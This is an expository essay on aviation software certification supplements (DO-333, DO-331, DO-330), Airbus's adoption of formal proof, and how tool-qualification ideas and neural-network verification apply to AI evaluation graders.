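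The formal contract has three behaviours. If the channel is busy, the function returns BUSY. If it isn't busy and there is an error, the function returns ERROR. If it is neither busy nor in error, the function returns OK. Together they cover the four combinations of the two bits:

| Busy bit | Error bit | Behaviour that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Not busy, no error | OK |
| 0 | 1 | Not busy, error | ERROR |
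| 1 | 0 | Busy | BUSY |
| 1 | 1 | Busy | BUSY |

Each combination appears under exactly one behaviour, so the contract has no gaps or overlaps. It also requires the function to read the register exactly once. If the function read the register separately for each bit, the transfer might end between the two reads, and the function would combine bits from different moments.

The C code reads the register and sets the result to OK. If the busy bit is 1, it changes the result to BUSY. Otherwise, if the error bit is 1, it changes the result to ERROR. The tool proved automatically that this code fulfils the contract.

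Now suppose the engineer forgets the error behaviour, so the contract covers only a busy channel and a transfer that ended without an error. A programmer working from it might write a function that returns OK whenever the channel isn't busy, and the tool would prove both behaviours. But the function would also return OK after a failed transfer, and other software might use data that never arrived. The completeness check reveals the mistake, because no behaviour applies when the busy bit is 0 and the error bit is 1. Airbus runs this check even for functions that it tests instead of proving.

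Structural coverage would have missed this mistake, so in this example at least, the substitute is better than the check it replaces. The two behaviours lead to two tests, one with a busy channel and one with a successful transfer. These tests run every statement of the faulty function and take its only decision both ways, so coverage would be complete even by the Level A measure. Coverage analysis would have revealed the missing requirement only if the programmer had written a branch for errors anyway, because neither test would have run that branch.

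An overlap causes a different problem. If the error behaviour applied whenever the error bit was 1, the function would have to return both BUSY and ERROR when both bits were 1. No program can do that, so the proof would fail and someone would notice.

The other activities can catch problems that the contract can't. If the programmer also made the result depend on a debugging flag, the data flow check would show a dependency that isn't in the design. If the programmer instead added a final branch for the case where both bits are 1, that branch could never run, because the code would already have dealt with every busy channel. The proof would still succeed, so a reviewer would have to find the useless branch.

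However, the completeness check has a serious limit, because it can pass even when a requirement is missing. Suppose the engineer doesn't know about the error bit and writes just two behaviours: BUSY if the channel is busy and OK if it isn't. These cover every case without overlap, and the faulty function satisfies them. Only a comparison with the higher-level requirements or the hardware's data sheet would expose the omission. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect all missing requirements.

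The published contract may have a gap of this kind. According to a comment in the design, the busy bit is also 0 after a channel abort, but the contract doesn't mention aborts. If an abort leaves the error bit at 0, the contract requires the function to return OK, which the design defines as a successful transfer. Another part of the driver may deal with aborts, or they may be impossible in this system, but neither the proof nor the completeness check can show whether that is so.

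### From source code to the program that flies

The proof of the status function covers its C code, but the aircraft runs the compiled code, and a compiler bug could make the program read the wrong bit. DO-333 therefore makes property preservation between source code and compiled code a separate objective.

Developers can approach property preservation by avoiding language features that are hard to trace, choosing compiler settings that keep the structure of the source code, and then comparing the source with the compiled code. DO-178C already requires Level A developers to verify compiled code that they can't trace to the source. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* warns that property preservation also requires developers to consider how the traceable code behaves.

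AdaCore, which sells compilers and proof tools, suggests another approach for SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. Contracts in SPARK can also run as part of the program. The developer runs its higher-level tests once with the contracts switched on, and if no contract fails, AdaCore concludes that the compiler translated the expected behaviour properly. This conclusion seems too generous, because the tests support it only for the inputs they use, and if the developer later switches the contracts off, the program that flies differs slightly from the one it tested.

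A verified compiler such as CompCert gives much stronger evidence, because it comes with a formal proof that the compiled program preserves the meaning of the source code. Brahmi and colleagues report that Airbus was moving CompCert into operational projects, where it would also remove the need for the tracing usually done at Level A. A developer can also avoid the question by analysing the executable code, as the tools for stack usage do. This isn't practical for most properties, and AdaCore still calls property preservation "an open topic".

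Even a perfect compiler wouldn't make testing unnecessary. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* notes that developers still need to test the executable code for problems such as brief hardware faults and incorrect handling of interrupts (signals that make the processor pause its current task to run another). A proof about the program provides little evidence about either problem unless someone has modelled the hardware in great detail. AbsInt sells formal analysis tools, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate the need for testing.

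### Evidence of soundness

DO-333 requires applicants to justify soundness but gives them little guidance on what evidence to submit. Joyce raised this problem before publication. The logic, the software that implements it, any extra axioms and the assumptions about the subject must all be sound, and an authority needs objective evidence for each. Two years after publication, Tudor still found no specific guidance on how to present results or justify soundness, and thought tool qualification would "probably" help.

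The prototype from Critical Systems Labs shows how such guidance might look. An applicant would have to identify its method precisely enough for a third party to repeat all the work. It would have to prove every supporting lemma and validate every assumption. A report that contained only the words "Theorem Proved" would not be detailed enough. The applicant would also have to show that no error in the formulation had made the theorem trivially true, for example through contradictory assumptions.

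The prototype would also let an authority reject a single result that covers many requirements if a reviewer can't easily see how the result relates to each of them. This rule is reasonable for certification, because an authority has to be able to tell which objective a piece of evidence supports, and a test normally addresses only a few requirements. Some researchers would dislike the rule, because one powerful theorem about a whole system can be worth more than many small ones.

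### Mixing proof and tests in one component

The other major gap was coverage. The subgroup concluded that developers could practically establish coverage for a software component with either a formal approach or a test-based one, "but not a combination of the two". As a result, according to AbsInt, if a developer uses any low-level testing to verify a component's low-level requirements, the whole component becomes subject to test coverage analysis.

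If a developer can prove 90 of a component's 100 functions but has to test the other 10, those 10 oblige the developer to measure structural coverage for all 100. The measurement will show the 90 proved functions as unexercised unless the developer tests them too, which would eliminate most of the savings from proving them. Under the 2010 draft, a developer who couldn't show that the requirements were complete also had to go back to structural coverage analysis. Joyce worried that without a practical substitute for that analysis, developers might have to do almost as much testing as before.

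The subgroup had a technical reason to be careful. When a tool proves something about one function, the proof assumes that every function it calls fulfils its own contract for all permitted inputs. Testing a called function shows this only for the inputs tested. A proved function might pass 0 to a function that nobody tested with 0, and the resulting error would go undetected even though the proof and the tests were both done correctly.

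Developers have tried to get around the problem by separating the code they prove from the code they test. AdaCore recommends an architecture that does this by component. Brahmi and colleagues explain that Airbus chose between proof and testing for each function. A configuration file ensures that each function is either proved or tested to the required structural coverage. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the assumption at the boundary between proved and tested code. Critical Systems Labs would require the applicant to explain in its certification plan how the combination of proof and testing avoids gaps, and DO-333 would have been better with a similar requirement.

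### Neutral rules and usable detail

Joyce doesn't consider these open questions a shortcoming of the supplement. They follow from the wish to keep it "technology neutral", so that the same rules would accommodate all established formal methods and hopefully many future ones.

There is a good case for conditions that don't favor any one formal method. With a theorem prover, finding a proof can be very hard, but Brown and colleagues note that checking a finished proof automatically is usually trivial, so an independent checker could provide much of the evidence. An applicant using a model checker must show that the search covered every state, and one using abstract interpretation must argue that the simplified calculation accounts for everything the program can do. Requiring a checkable proof would have suited theorem provers but might have excluded the tools that calculate stack limits, which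 were already among the most useful formal tools in aviation.

However, neutrality meant that applicants and authorities still had to negotiate what made a justification convincing, even though they no longer had to argue about whether proof could count. NASA expected users to need more guidance and in 2012 commissioned the worked examples in Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*. In December 2013, a workshop at the University of Cambridge was still trying to draft a standard to help authorities decide how many tests a theorem prover's results could replace.

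Examples can supply detail without narrowing the rules. An appendix to DO-333 includes several, among them a unit proof with Caveat for a function that checks whether every location in a block of flash memory holds the same value. But examples go out of date sooner than principles do. By 2018, Airbus was replacing Caveat, which Brahmi and colleagues call obsolete, but the supplement had not changed.

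The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, publishes short clarifications, which would be a natural place for newer examples. Its *Missing references in DO-333/ED-216 Annex FM.A Table FM.A-10* (2022) supplies two references that the committee had left out of a table almost eleven years earlier. But the group can't change the supplement, and its papers don't represent any regulator's official position, so an applicant who followed one of its examples would have no assurance that the authority would accept the result. The committee could have kept its three conditions unchanged and asked the FAA and EASA to endorse one complete set of evidence for each family of methods. The agencies could then have replaced those sets as the tools changed.

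## Crediting models, simulations and tools: DO-331 and DO-330

Few avionics companies had earned certification credit for proof when the committee wrote DO-333, but many already worked with models. Engineers draw flight-control logic as a diagram of connected blocks, run it on a desktop computer to check its behavior, and often use a code generator to turn it into source code, as Dassault did for its Falcon jets.

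The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1053 Use of Supplements Clarifications* (2020) reprints the committee's reasons for writing a supplement on models, DO-331. Developers used models in critical aircraft software before DO-178B, which contained no special guidance on them. As the tools developed, people disagreed about how the objectives applied. A diagram could count as a requirement, a design or a kind of source code, and this classification determined what the developer had to check it against.

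### What a model counts as

DO-331 distinguishes specification models from design models. A specification model expresses high-level requirements, such as what the software does and how it communicates with other systems, but leaves out the internal design. A design model contains the low-level requirements and the architecture, including data structures and control flow. In a Japanese guide to DO-331, the Model Based Aviation Consortium (2024) explains that a model from which a developer generates source code is a design model. A company therefore can't call such a model a specification model to avoid the checks on design.

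Every model also needs requirements above it. *DO-178C / ED-12C Model Based Supplement* (Lionne, 2011) presents this as one of DO-331's basic concepts. Pierre Lionne co-chaired the subgroup that wrote the supplement.

Suppose a warning light must come on after a sensor gives three invalid readings in a row. The engineer models this with a counter that goes up with each invalid reading, but forgets to reset it after a valid one. Three invalid readings spread over an hour will now turn on the light. The code generator reproduces the mistake, and the program passes every test derived from the model, so only a comparison with the original requirement reveals the error.

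The rule applies no matter who draws the model. Sometimes systems engineers give the software team a model that serves as both the high-level and low-level requirements. According to Lionne, the developer must then show that the executable code complies with both the model and the requirements above it. Otherwise, merging the two levels would remove one of the comparisons DO-178 relies on.

### What simulation can earn

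To simulate a model for credit, the developer writes simulation cases from the requirements above the model, runs them and records the results. For the warning light, one case could be two invalid readings, a valid one and another invalid one. The light should stay off, but the faulty model turns it on.

MathWorks' *Qualified Model Verification* lists objectives that simulation can satisfy for a design, including compliance with the high-level requirements, consistency and the accuracy of algorithms. The FAA and EASA are more cautious than MathWorks, which sells simulation software. They want the applicant to name each review or analysis objective that it plans to meet by simulation, and to justify in detail how the simulation fully satisfies it. Reviews and analyses must cover the rest. This is a good rule, because a simulation shows only how the model behaves for the inputs someone chose.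 It does little to reveal an ambiguous requirement, for instance, which a careful reader might notice.

The most contentious issue was whether simulation could replace tests of the compiled program on the aircraft's own computer. Some earlier projects had done this, according to Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178C brings modern technology to safety-critical software development* (2012), but the full committee decided that developers must still verify the executable code on that computer. The article's two writers worked for companies that sell avionics software tools, but Lionne also says that simulation can't meet the objectives for testing hardware and software together, although it can help meet some other testing objectives. For example, a calculation that finishes in time on a desktop computer may take too long on the aircraft's slower processor.

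The simulator could also be wrong. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) reports that the committee addressed this only for simulations used to earn credit for checking the model, because using simulation to reduce testing was controversial. For those simulations, an applicant may propose not to qualify the simulator. This seems acceptable mainly because later tests of the compiled program could still reveal a mistake.

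The committee asked for more when a developer tests a program on an emulator and wants the results to count as evidence that it works on the aircraft's computer. The developer has to show that the two environments are equivalent, for example by running a representative set of tests in both and comparing the results. The developer gets credit only for tests in which the emulator would reveal the same errors as the aircraft's computer.

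### Looking for unintended functions

A model can also do something that nobody asked for. For example, the engineer might add a switch to the warning-light diagram that keeps the light off during maintenance, then forget to remove it. The code generator turns the switch into code, which traces perfectly to the model. If testers work from the model, they will test the switch too, and structural coverage of the code will be complete.

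DO-331 therefore adds model coverage analysis, which Lionne describes as a way to detect unintended functions in a model. The developer takes the cases derived from the higher requirements and checks which parts of the model they have exercised. Those requirements don't include a maintenance switch, so no case turns it on, and that part of the diagram remains unexercised. The developer then has to find out why, as with unexercised code.

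This applies the reasoning behind structural coverage one step earlier. DO-333 needed substitutes for coverage because a proof doesn't run anything, but a simulation runs the model, so the DO-331 subgroup could adapt the existing check. The check works only if the simulation cases come from the higher-level requirements. If an engineer instead writes a case for each block in the diagram, coverage will be complete but won't reveal any unintended functions.

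### From two kinds of tool to five levels

DO-178B divided the tools that needed qualification into development tools, such as code generators, which could insert an error into the product, and verification tools, which could only fail to detect one. Developers had to qualify a development tool to the same objectives as the airborne software it helped to produce, but for a verification tool they only had to show that it met its operational requirements under normal conditions.

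Some of the objectives for development tools made little sense. As Pothon points out, a stack overflow in a tool on an engineer's computer doesn't have the same consequences as one in flight. The category of verification tools was also too broad, since it covered both programs that check the layout of source code and proof tools whose results replace tests.

The committee moved the guidance into a separate document, DO-330, and replaced the two categories with three criteria. The criteria determine which of five tool qualification levels (TQLs) applies, with TQL-1 the strictest. The levels below come from the FAA's 2017 circular.

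| Criterion | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: The tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: The tool could miss an error, and the developer also uses its result to drop other activities | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: The tool could miss an error, and its result counts only for the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Compilers usually don't need it because tests of the compiled program verify their output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5, the level that applies to most tools. At TQL-5, the user treats the tool as a black box and needs no information about how its maker developed it.

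Even qualification at TQL-1 provides limited assurance. According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator provides confidence that what is in the model is in the code, but not that the model is right.

### One analysis tool, four uses

If a developer of Level A software has a tool that searches source code for possible divisions by zero, the evidence the developer needs depends on how they use the results.

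| Use of the tool | What the developer drops | Level | Evidence about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers look into its warnings but still do every review and test | Nothing | None | None |
| Reviewers stop looking for divisions by zero | The check that the tool automates | TQL-5 | The tool does what the user needs, in the place where it is used |
| Testers also stop trying to provoke divisions by zero | A different check | TQL-4 | In addition, a description of all the tool's functions and its architecture, and verification that it meets its requirements |
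| The tool also rewrites faulty lines by itself | Review of the new lines | TQL-1 | About as much as for the airborne software itself |

The first three uses can involve the same program and output. Pothon explains the increase at TQL-4 by comparing verification to a series of filters. Dropping the tests removes a filter that might have caught what the tool missed. Airbus's use of Caveat in place of unit tests would probably fall under criterion 2. If so, the light qualification Airbus had to provide under DO-178B would no longer be enough at Level A or B.

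If the tool's maker can't supply the information needed for TQL-4, the developer can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 but must keep the tests. This is better than accepting or rejecting the tool outright, because the tool gets only as much credit as the available evidence supports.

A developer can also gain more credit for a tool over time. Pothon describes a developer that qualifies a tool at TQL-5 and records the results on real projects. If a later verification activity never finds an error, the developer can propose dropping that activity and use the tool's service history to help reach TQL-4.

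But a clean record may be weak evidence. Suppose the tool misses one error in 50, and the code contains 20 errors of the relevant kind. Even if the later tests catch everything the tool misses, there is about a two-thirds chance that they will find nothing (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). The authority should therefore ask how many errors there were to find. The developer could also plant known errors to see whether the tool and the tests detect them.

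Complicated tools are hard to qualify at any level. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, and describes a study in which Rockwell Collins simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker. The study, reported in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, also investigated having the model checker produce a certificate that records its proof, which a separate program then checks. The developer would qualify that program instead of the model checker.

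A developer could also run two different tools and compare their results, which DO-330 mentions as an alternative to qualifying one. According to Pothon, the user group tried to write a paper on this but couldn't reach a consensus and withdrew the proposal.

### How the committee's text became a means of compliance

Regulators took more than a year and a half to accept the December 2011 package. The FAA's AC 20-115C, *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), recognised the new RTCA documents on 19 July 2013. EASA's *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013) updated the European equivalent, AMC 20-115, that September. Before these changes, a developer could propose the new documents for a project but couldn't point to general acceptance by either agency.

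The two agencies replaced these texts with version D in 2017, after two years of work with industry and a joint public consultation (Aviation Today, 2017). Version D contains the clause on justifying the use of simulation for each objective. It also covers older tools when a developer brings existing software up to DO-178C. A verification tool qualified under DO-178B can keep its qualification if the new rules call for TQL-5, but the developer must requalify it if they call for TQL-4.

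Recognition also created obligations. An applicant who chooses to use the FAA's circular must follow it in all applicable respects, and should apply DO-331 if it develops software from models. Drone makers worried that the supplements would burden them and that tool qualification would restrain innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replied that the supplements let developers get credit, and that developers can avoid the options that need the most justification, such as using simulation to replace verification of the executable code. A committee that writes rules for a technique already in wide use should expect this complaint, because some companies will have been using the technique with less evidence than the rules require.

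The regulator's staff also have to learn the new rules. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, tells them to check that the developer has chosen the right TQL for how it uses a software tool, and rates this as a significant change to their work.

### Test harnesses and automated graders

AI evaluation depends on similar tools. A test harness gives tasks to a model and records what it does. An automated grader, often another language model, judges the answers, and benchmark software turns the judgements into scores. If the harness cuts off long answers and the grader counts them as failures, the model's score drops. In a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a low score looks reassuring, so people might not investigate it.

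A standards committee could set the evidence for such tools by what their output replaces. Take a grader that looks for harmful answers in 10,000 conversations:

- If people still read every conversation and the grader only suggests which to read first, it needs no qualification.
- If the grader replaces the readers, the developer should compare its judgements with those of people on a representative sample.
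- If the developer also cites the grader's results to cancel a separate test by outside experts, it should provide more evidence, including how the grader works and what it is known to miss.
- If the developer trains the model on the grader's judgements without checking them, the grader can introduce errors into the product. It then resembles a code generator more than a verification tool.

The committee could build on DO-330, which lets other industries define their own criteria and levels and then use its objectives. But a black-box check is better suited to a tool with clear requirements and repeatable results than to a language model, whose mistakes may depend on small changes in wording. An AI standard may therefore need more evidence for graders than TQL-5 requires, even when a grader replaces only one check.

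DO-330 also addresses tools that check other tools. Pothon describes guidance on preventing one error from affecting both, for example by having separate teams develop them with different technical approaches. Preventing such shared errors would be difficult if a grader were built from the same language model as the system under test.

Updates are also a problem, because DO-330 lets a developer reuse a tool's qualification without further work only if the version, requirements and operating environment are unchanged. A developer that rents a grader over the internet may not know when the supplier has changed it. The standard should require a fixed version, or a new comparison with human judgements after every update. Where a short program can check the answers, for example by running code that the model has written, the developer should qualify and use that program instead of a grader.

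## What industry did with the formal methods supplement after 2011

Once DO-333 was available, companies no longer had to justify formal proof as an alternative method, and the committee hoped more of them would use it. But in February 2017, more than five years after publication, Moy reported that no avionics certification project had acknowledged using the supplement. According to Moy, a major obstacle was disagreement about how to apply it, despite the committee's significant efforts to explain it.

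### Five years without an acknowledged user

Moy's statement covers only what companies had made public, so some may have used DO-333 without saying so. Avionics companies have little reason to publish their certification evidence. The FAA and EASA are better placed to know, because applicants describe their methods in the plans they submit. They could publish a yearly count of the plans that use each supplement, with no companies named, so that standards committees would know whether their rules were being used.

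Moy manages SPARK, the proof-oriented version of Ada, for AdaCore. The article presents a detailed process for using SPARK under DO-333, so it suited AdaCore to describe the problem as a lack of guidance. But AdaCore would also have gained from naming a customer who had used the supplement, which makes the admission that there was no known user more credible.

The tools predated the supplement. Moy notes that Lockheed Martin used SPARK in 1997 for the control software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and that BAE Systems later used it to prove critical properties of that software during maintenance. The remaining problem was turning a proof into evidence that an authority would accept. Suppose two applicants have to justify the soundness of the same tool. One submits published papers about the method, the other submits test results for the tool, and neither knows whether the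 authority will want both. A project manager with a delivery date will probably choose unit tests, because everyone knows what evidence is required for them.

AdaCore's process removes some of this uncertainty by going through the objectives one at a time. The developer writes the low-level requirements as SPARK contracts, and the tool checks the source code against them and looks for errors such as arithmetic overflow or reads of uninitialized variables. People must still do some reviews, especially for the activities that replace structural coverage.

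In AdaCore's check on the compiler, the developer runs the integration tests with the contracts switched on, then repeats them with the contracts switched off and confirms that the outputs are identical. The second run is needed because the program that flies normally doesn't contain the contracts. Moy settles for tests because no reasonable approach seemed able to show that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in every case. Airbus disagreed and chose the verified compiler CompCert.

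AdaCore had discussed its process with the FAA and EASA on behalf of future applicants. This was sensible for a vendor, because one discussion could help many customers, but neither agency had yet accepted the process on an acknowledged project.

### NASA's worked examples

NASA had commissioned its worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to help applicants and certification authorities with this difficulty. The main result was Cofer and Miller's *Formal methods case studies for DO-333* (2014), a 198-page report that is longer than the 118-page supplement itself.

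Cofer and Miller used the same example, a flight guidance system with two channels, in all three case studies. Such a system compares the aircraft's position and motion with what the pilots have selected, and calculates steering commands. Each case study showed how one class of formal method could produce evidence for DO-178C's verification objectives.

- **Theorem proving** derives a property by logical steps, as in a mathematical proof. Moy writes that deductive methods of this kind can prove non-trivial properties of software because they deal with one function at a time. In return, engineers have to write a contract for each function.
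- **Model checking** needs little human help, but the number of states to search grows very quickly. A model with 40 independent on/off signals already has about a trillion combinations, and the search may never finish.
- **Abstract interpretation** is, in Moy's view, well suited to checking simple properties across a whole program, although the analysis can also become too large to complete.

For a flight guidance system, an engineer might use model checking to show that two incompatible modes are never active together, and abstract interpretation to show that no calculation divides by zero. Seeing all three techniques applied to one system lets a reader compare their evidence and choose the technique that fits the objective. This is more useful than three success stories about unrelated products, each chosen because it suited the technique.

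The case studies concentrated on verification evidence and were not meant to represent a complete certification effort. No aircraft's approval depended on them. A reader could therefore learn what reasonable evidence looks like, but not whether an authority would accept it on a real project or what else the authority would ask for.

This probably explains why the report did not settle the matter. Moy cited it when working out which objectives SPARK could meet, but still saw no consensus three years after it came out. The examples had helped a tool maker write a process, which is useful, but less so than helping to get an aircraft approved.

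NASA also published the documents from the 2014 to 2016 simulated qualification of Kind 2. Applicants could then study examples of both the proof evidence and the tool evidence, but no authority had ruled on either in a real certification.

### Airbus rebuilds its process

Authorities had already accepted Airbus's unit proofs on the A380, whereas the case studies had no such acceptance. Even so, Brahmi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the formal techniques Airbus had introduced "here and there" had improved efficiency only to a limited extent. They put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software at the company.

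Brahmi and colleagues blamed this on the work surrounding the proofs. Engineers still wrote detailed designs in informal pseudo-code, which someone then had to translate by hand into input for the proof tool. Even a fast prover can save little time if its input takes long to prepare. The older test systems were also incompatible with formal methods, and the tools did not work together.

Airbus therefore redesigned the whole process under the name "New Ways of Working". Engineers describe the software's structure in one formal language and the required behaviour of each function, its contract, in another. Airbus's own compilers turn these descriptions into code templates, documentation, and input for either proof or testing. If a function is too hard to prove, the engineer can switch to testing it without rewriting the contract. In one hardware driver, people wrote 22% of the design, code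 and unit verification data, and the tools generated the rest.

The tools also share information. For example, one analyser works out which functions a computed call could reach and passes the result to the tool that calculates stack limits.

Tool qualification also improved. Airbus has to qualify a tool for each combination of settings and machine type, and the number of combinations can be very large. Engineers used to repeat the qualification procedures for every combination, partly by hand. In the new process, the management software checks whether a tool is already qualified for the current combination and, if it isn't, runs the qualification tests automatically. This works well for frequent changes, provided that the tests are still suitable for the new settings.

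Better provers made the redesign more attractive. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) describes a collaboration between the French atomic energy commission and industry to automate more of the proofs in Frama-C, the successor to Caveat. If a project generates 10,000 formulas, raising the share proved automatically from 80% to 99% reduces the number left for people from 2,000 to 100.

### The figures from 2018 and 2019

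In 2018, Airbus was using the process on two medium-sized projects and did not yet have definite productivity measurements. A 2019 talk by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software*, covered three new products after two years of use, with about 60 developers involved.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit proof | About 90% of the implementation could be proved | 98.5% of 3,315 C functions were proved |
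| Human help | About 90% of proofs were automatic, once engineers had written the loop invariants | 10% of functions needed hand-written loop invariants, and 2.3% needed interactive proof |
| Cost and schedule | The target of cutting design and unit verification costs by 75% was not yet met; Airbus expected a 50% productivity gain | Developments kept to their schedules |

A loop invariant is a statement that remains true each time the program goes through a loop. The tool needs one because it can't check an unlimited number of passes one by one. For a function that adds up the readings from an aircraft's fuel tanks, the invariant could be that the running total equals the sum of the readings processed so far. This is true before the first pass, when the total is 0. If each pass adds the next reading correctly, it stays true, so at the end the total must include every tank. In the remaining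 2.3% of functions, the automatic prover got stuck and an engineer had to guide it.

The rise from 90% to 98.5% may be smaller than it looks, because the 2019 figure leaves out 230 routines written in assembly language, which unit proof can't handle. With those included, Airbus proved about 92% of all the routines. That is still remarkable for industrial software, and it shows that engineers normally used proof and fell back on testing.

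A count of functions also depends on how engineers divide the program. If a component has two functions and the tool can prove only one, the success rate is 50%. Dividing the provable function into nine smaller ones raises the rate to 90%, although the tool has proved nothing more about the component. Brahmi and colleagues acknowledge that "excessive splitting" sometimes occurred but do not say how much it affected the figures.

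Developers also sometimes wrote the code before the contract. This is a more serious problem for certification, because a contract based on the code will repeat any mistake in the code, and the proof will succeed anyway. Airbus planned stricter process checks and better review checklists.

The talk is also the best evidence here that a company was using the supplement. The authority had accepted the plans for software development and verification, and Airbus presented CompCert as part of how it complied with DO-333. However, the projects were unfinished, and Airbus intended to draw its full lessons after completing them. An authority that accepts a plan agrees with the proposed approach, but the applicant must still produce convincing results.

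### Correcting the supplement

RTCA's December 2011 version of DO-333 is still current, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software addresses questions about it in topic papers. Forum members coordinate each paper, and the executive committee approves its release. The forum also keeps a record of mistakes in the standards, which a future committee may consider.

In FTP1033, a 2022 paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software addressed an inconsistency in DO-333. The supplement calls for additional information about formal methods in the plan that an applicant submits to the authority, but its tables described the whole process of dealing with the authority as unchanged. An applicant who relied on the tables might have left that information out. The Forum told applicants to use the supplement's own section on the plan.

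This was easy to resolve because the rest of the supplement made the committee's intent clear. A topic paper can't settle Moy's complaint in the same way, because only the authority can decide how much evidence is enough.

### What made the difference at Airbus

Of the possible reasons for Airbus's progress, joining the tools into one process has the strongest evidence. Airbus had earned credit for unit proof since the A380, but the gains remained limited until it formalised the designs and connected the tools. It then made much wider use of proof, although the company, the kind of product and the precedent were the same. Better provers also contributed.

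Training was another large investment. Each developer took a 12-day course before starting, and specialists provided continuous support afterwards. For 60 developers, the courses alone add up to 720 working days, or roughly three person-years. Even so, some designs needed more rework than expected, because engineers found it hard to turn informal requirements into formal ones. A standards committee that estimates the cost of a new technique should include training, support and rework as well as the price of the tool.

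The early agreement with the authority probably mattered too, because it let Airbus commit all its new in-house avionics products to the process before the first ones were finished. A smaller company without Airbus's record would find it harder to take that risk.

Worked examples helped most when people could try the process on their own kind of software. Airbus prepared its process with mock-ups, guidelines and training material before developers relied on it. NASA's case studies gave other companies a starting point, but those companies still needed trained engineers, tools that fitted their code and a certification authority willing to agree to the plan. Airbus had built up all of these over two decades, so its success is weak evidence that publishing a supplement is enough to get a newcomer to use proof.

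## What AI verification techniques can and cannot show

DO-333 could set one threshold because every method it admits supports the same kind of claim, namely that a stated property holds for all inputs if the assumptions hold. AI verification techniques support claims of very different strength, so a committee needs to know which claim it is accepting.

*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026), a lecture on AI-generated code, lists what each technique produces and where it is weak. Testing produces concrete counterexamples but can't show that there are no bugs. Sound static analysis raises false alarms, and formal verification takes a lot of modelling. AI agents supply counterexamples and explanations, but an agent also "makes stuff up". A committee can sort the evidence about AI systems in a similar way.

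| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof about a network | The property holds for every input in a defined region | Inputs outside the region, and whether the property is the right one |
| Random tests without a failure | The failure rate under the tested conditions is probably below a limit | Rare failures, deliberate attacks and new conditions |
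| Benchmark, red-team or capability test | The model can do what it did in the test | What else it can do |
| Interpretability finding | A clue to why the model produced an output | Whether the explanation is true of the model |

Structural coverage, which aviation uses to check how much of a program's code the tests run, loses its meaning for neural networks. A typical network performs the same multiplications for every input, so a single test runs nearly all of its code. The network's behaviour comes from its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody wrote requirements for them.

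### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a simple function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the output has some property for every input in a region. The usual property is robustness, which means that an image keeps its label as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

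The simplest sound method, interval propagation, replaces each number with a range. For example, in the small network y = relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 − x2), it could represent x1 as the range [0.4, 0.6] and x2 as [0.1, 0.3].

1. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0.5, 0.9]. It is always positive, so relu doesn't change it.
2. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [0.1, 0.5], and relu doesn't change it either.
3. The smallest possible y is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.0, and the largest is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

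The method gives [0.0, 0.8]. ReLU changes nothing here, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, and its true range is [0.2, 0.6]. The method's range is too wide because it lets x1 take different values in the two terms. To reach 0.0, x1 would have to be 0.4 in the first term and 0.6 in the second.

Interval propagation can prove that y stays below 1, but not that y stays above 0.1, although both are true. The method is still sound because the calculated range contains every value the network can produce. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe this as erring on the safe side.

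Better verifiers keep track of how the numbers depend on each other. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes, geometric shapes that can represent such dependencies. They pass through a layer's weighted sums without loss of precision, so the approximation comes from functions such as relu. A verifier can also split the range of x1 into four equal parts and analyse each one. Interval propagation then gives [0.15, 0.65] for each part, which proves that y is above 0.1. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and cutting each into four would produce 4^3072 parts. Much of the research is about choosing splits that help.

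### How far the proofs reach

The best record of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property or finding a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Many of the problems were easy, though. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline, settled 1,551. The competing teams also vote on which problems go into the main track.

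A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) has 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be verified for it allow only a single pixel to change. The competition also includes two image classifiers built from transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They have around 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

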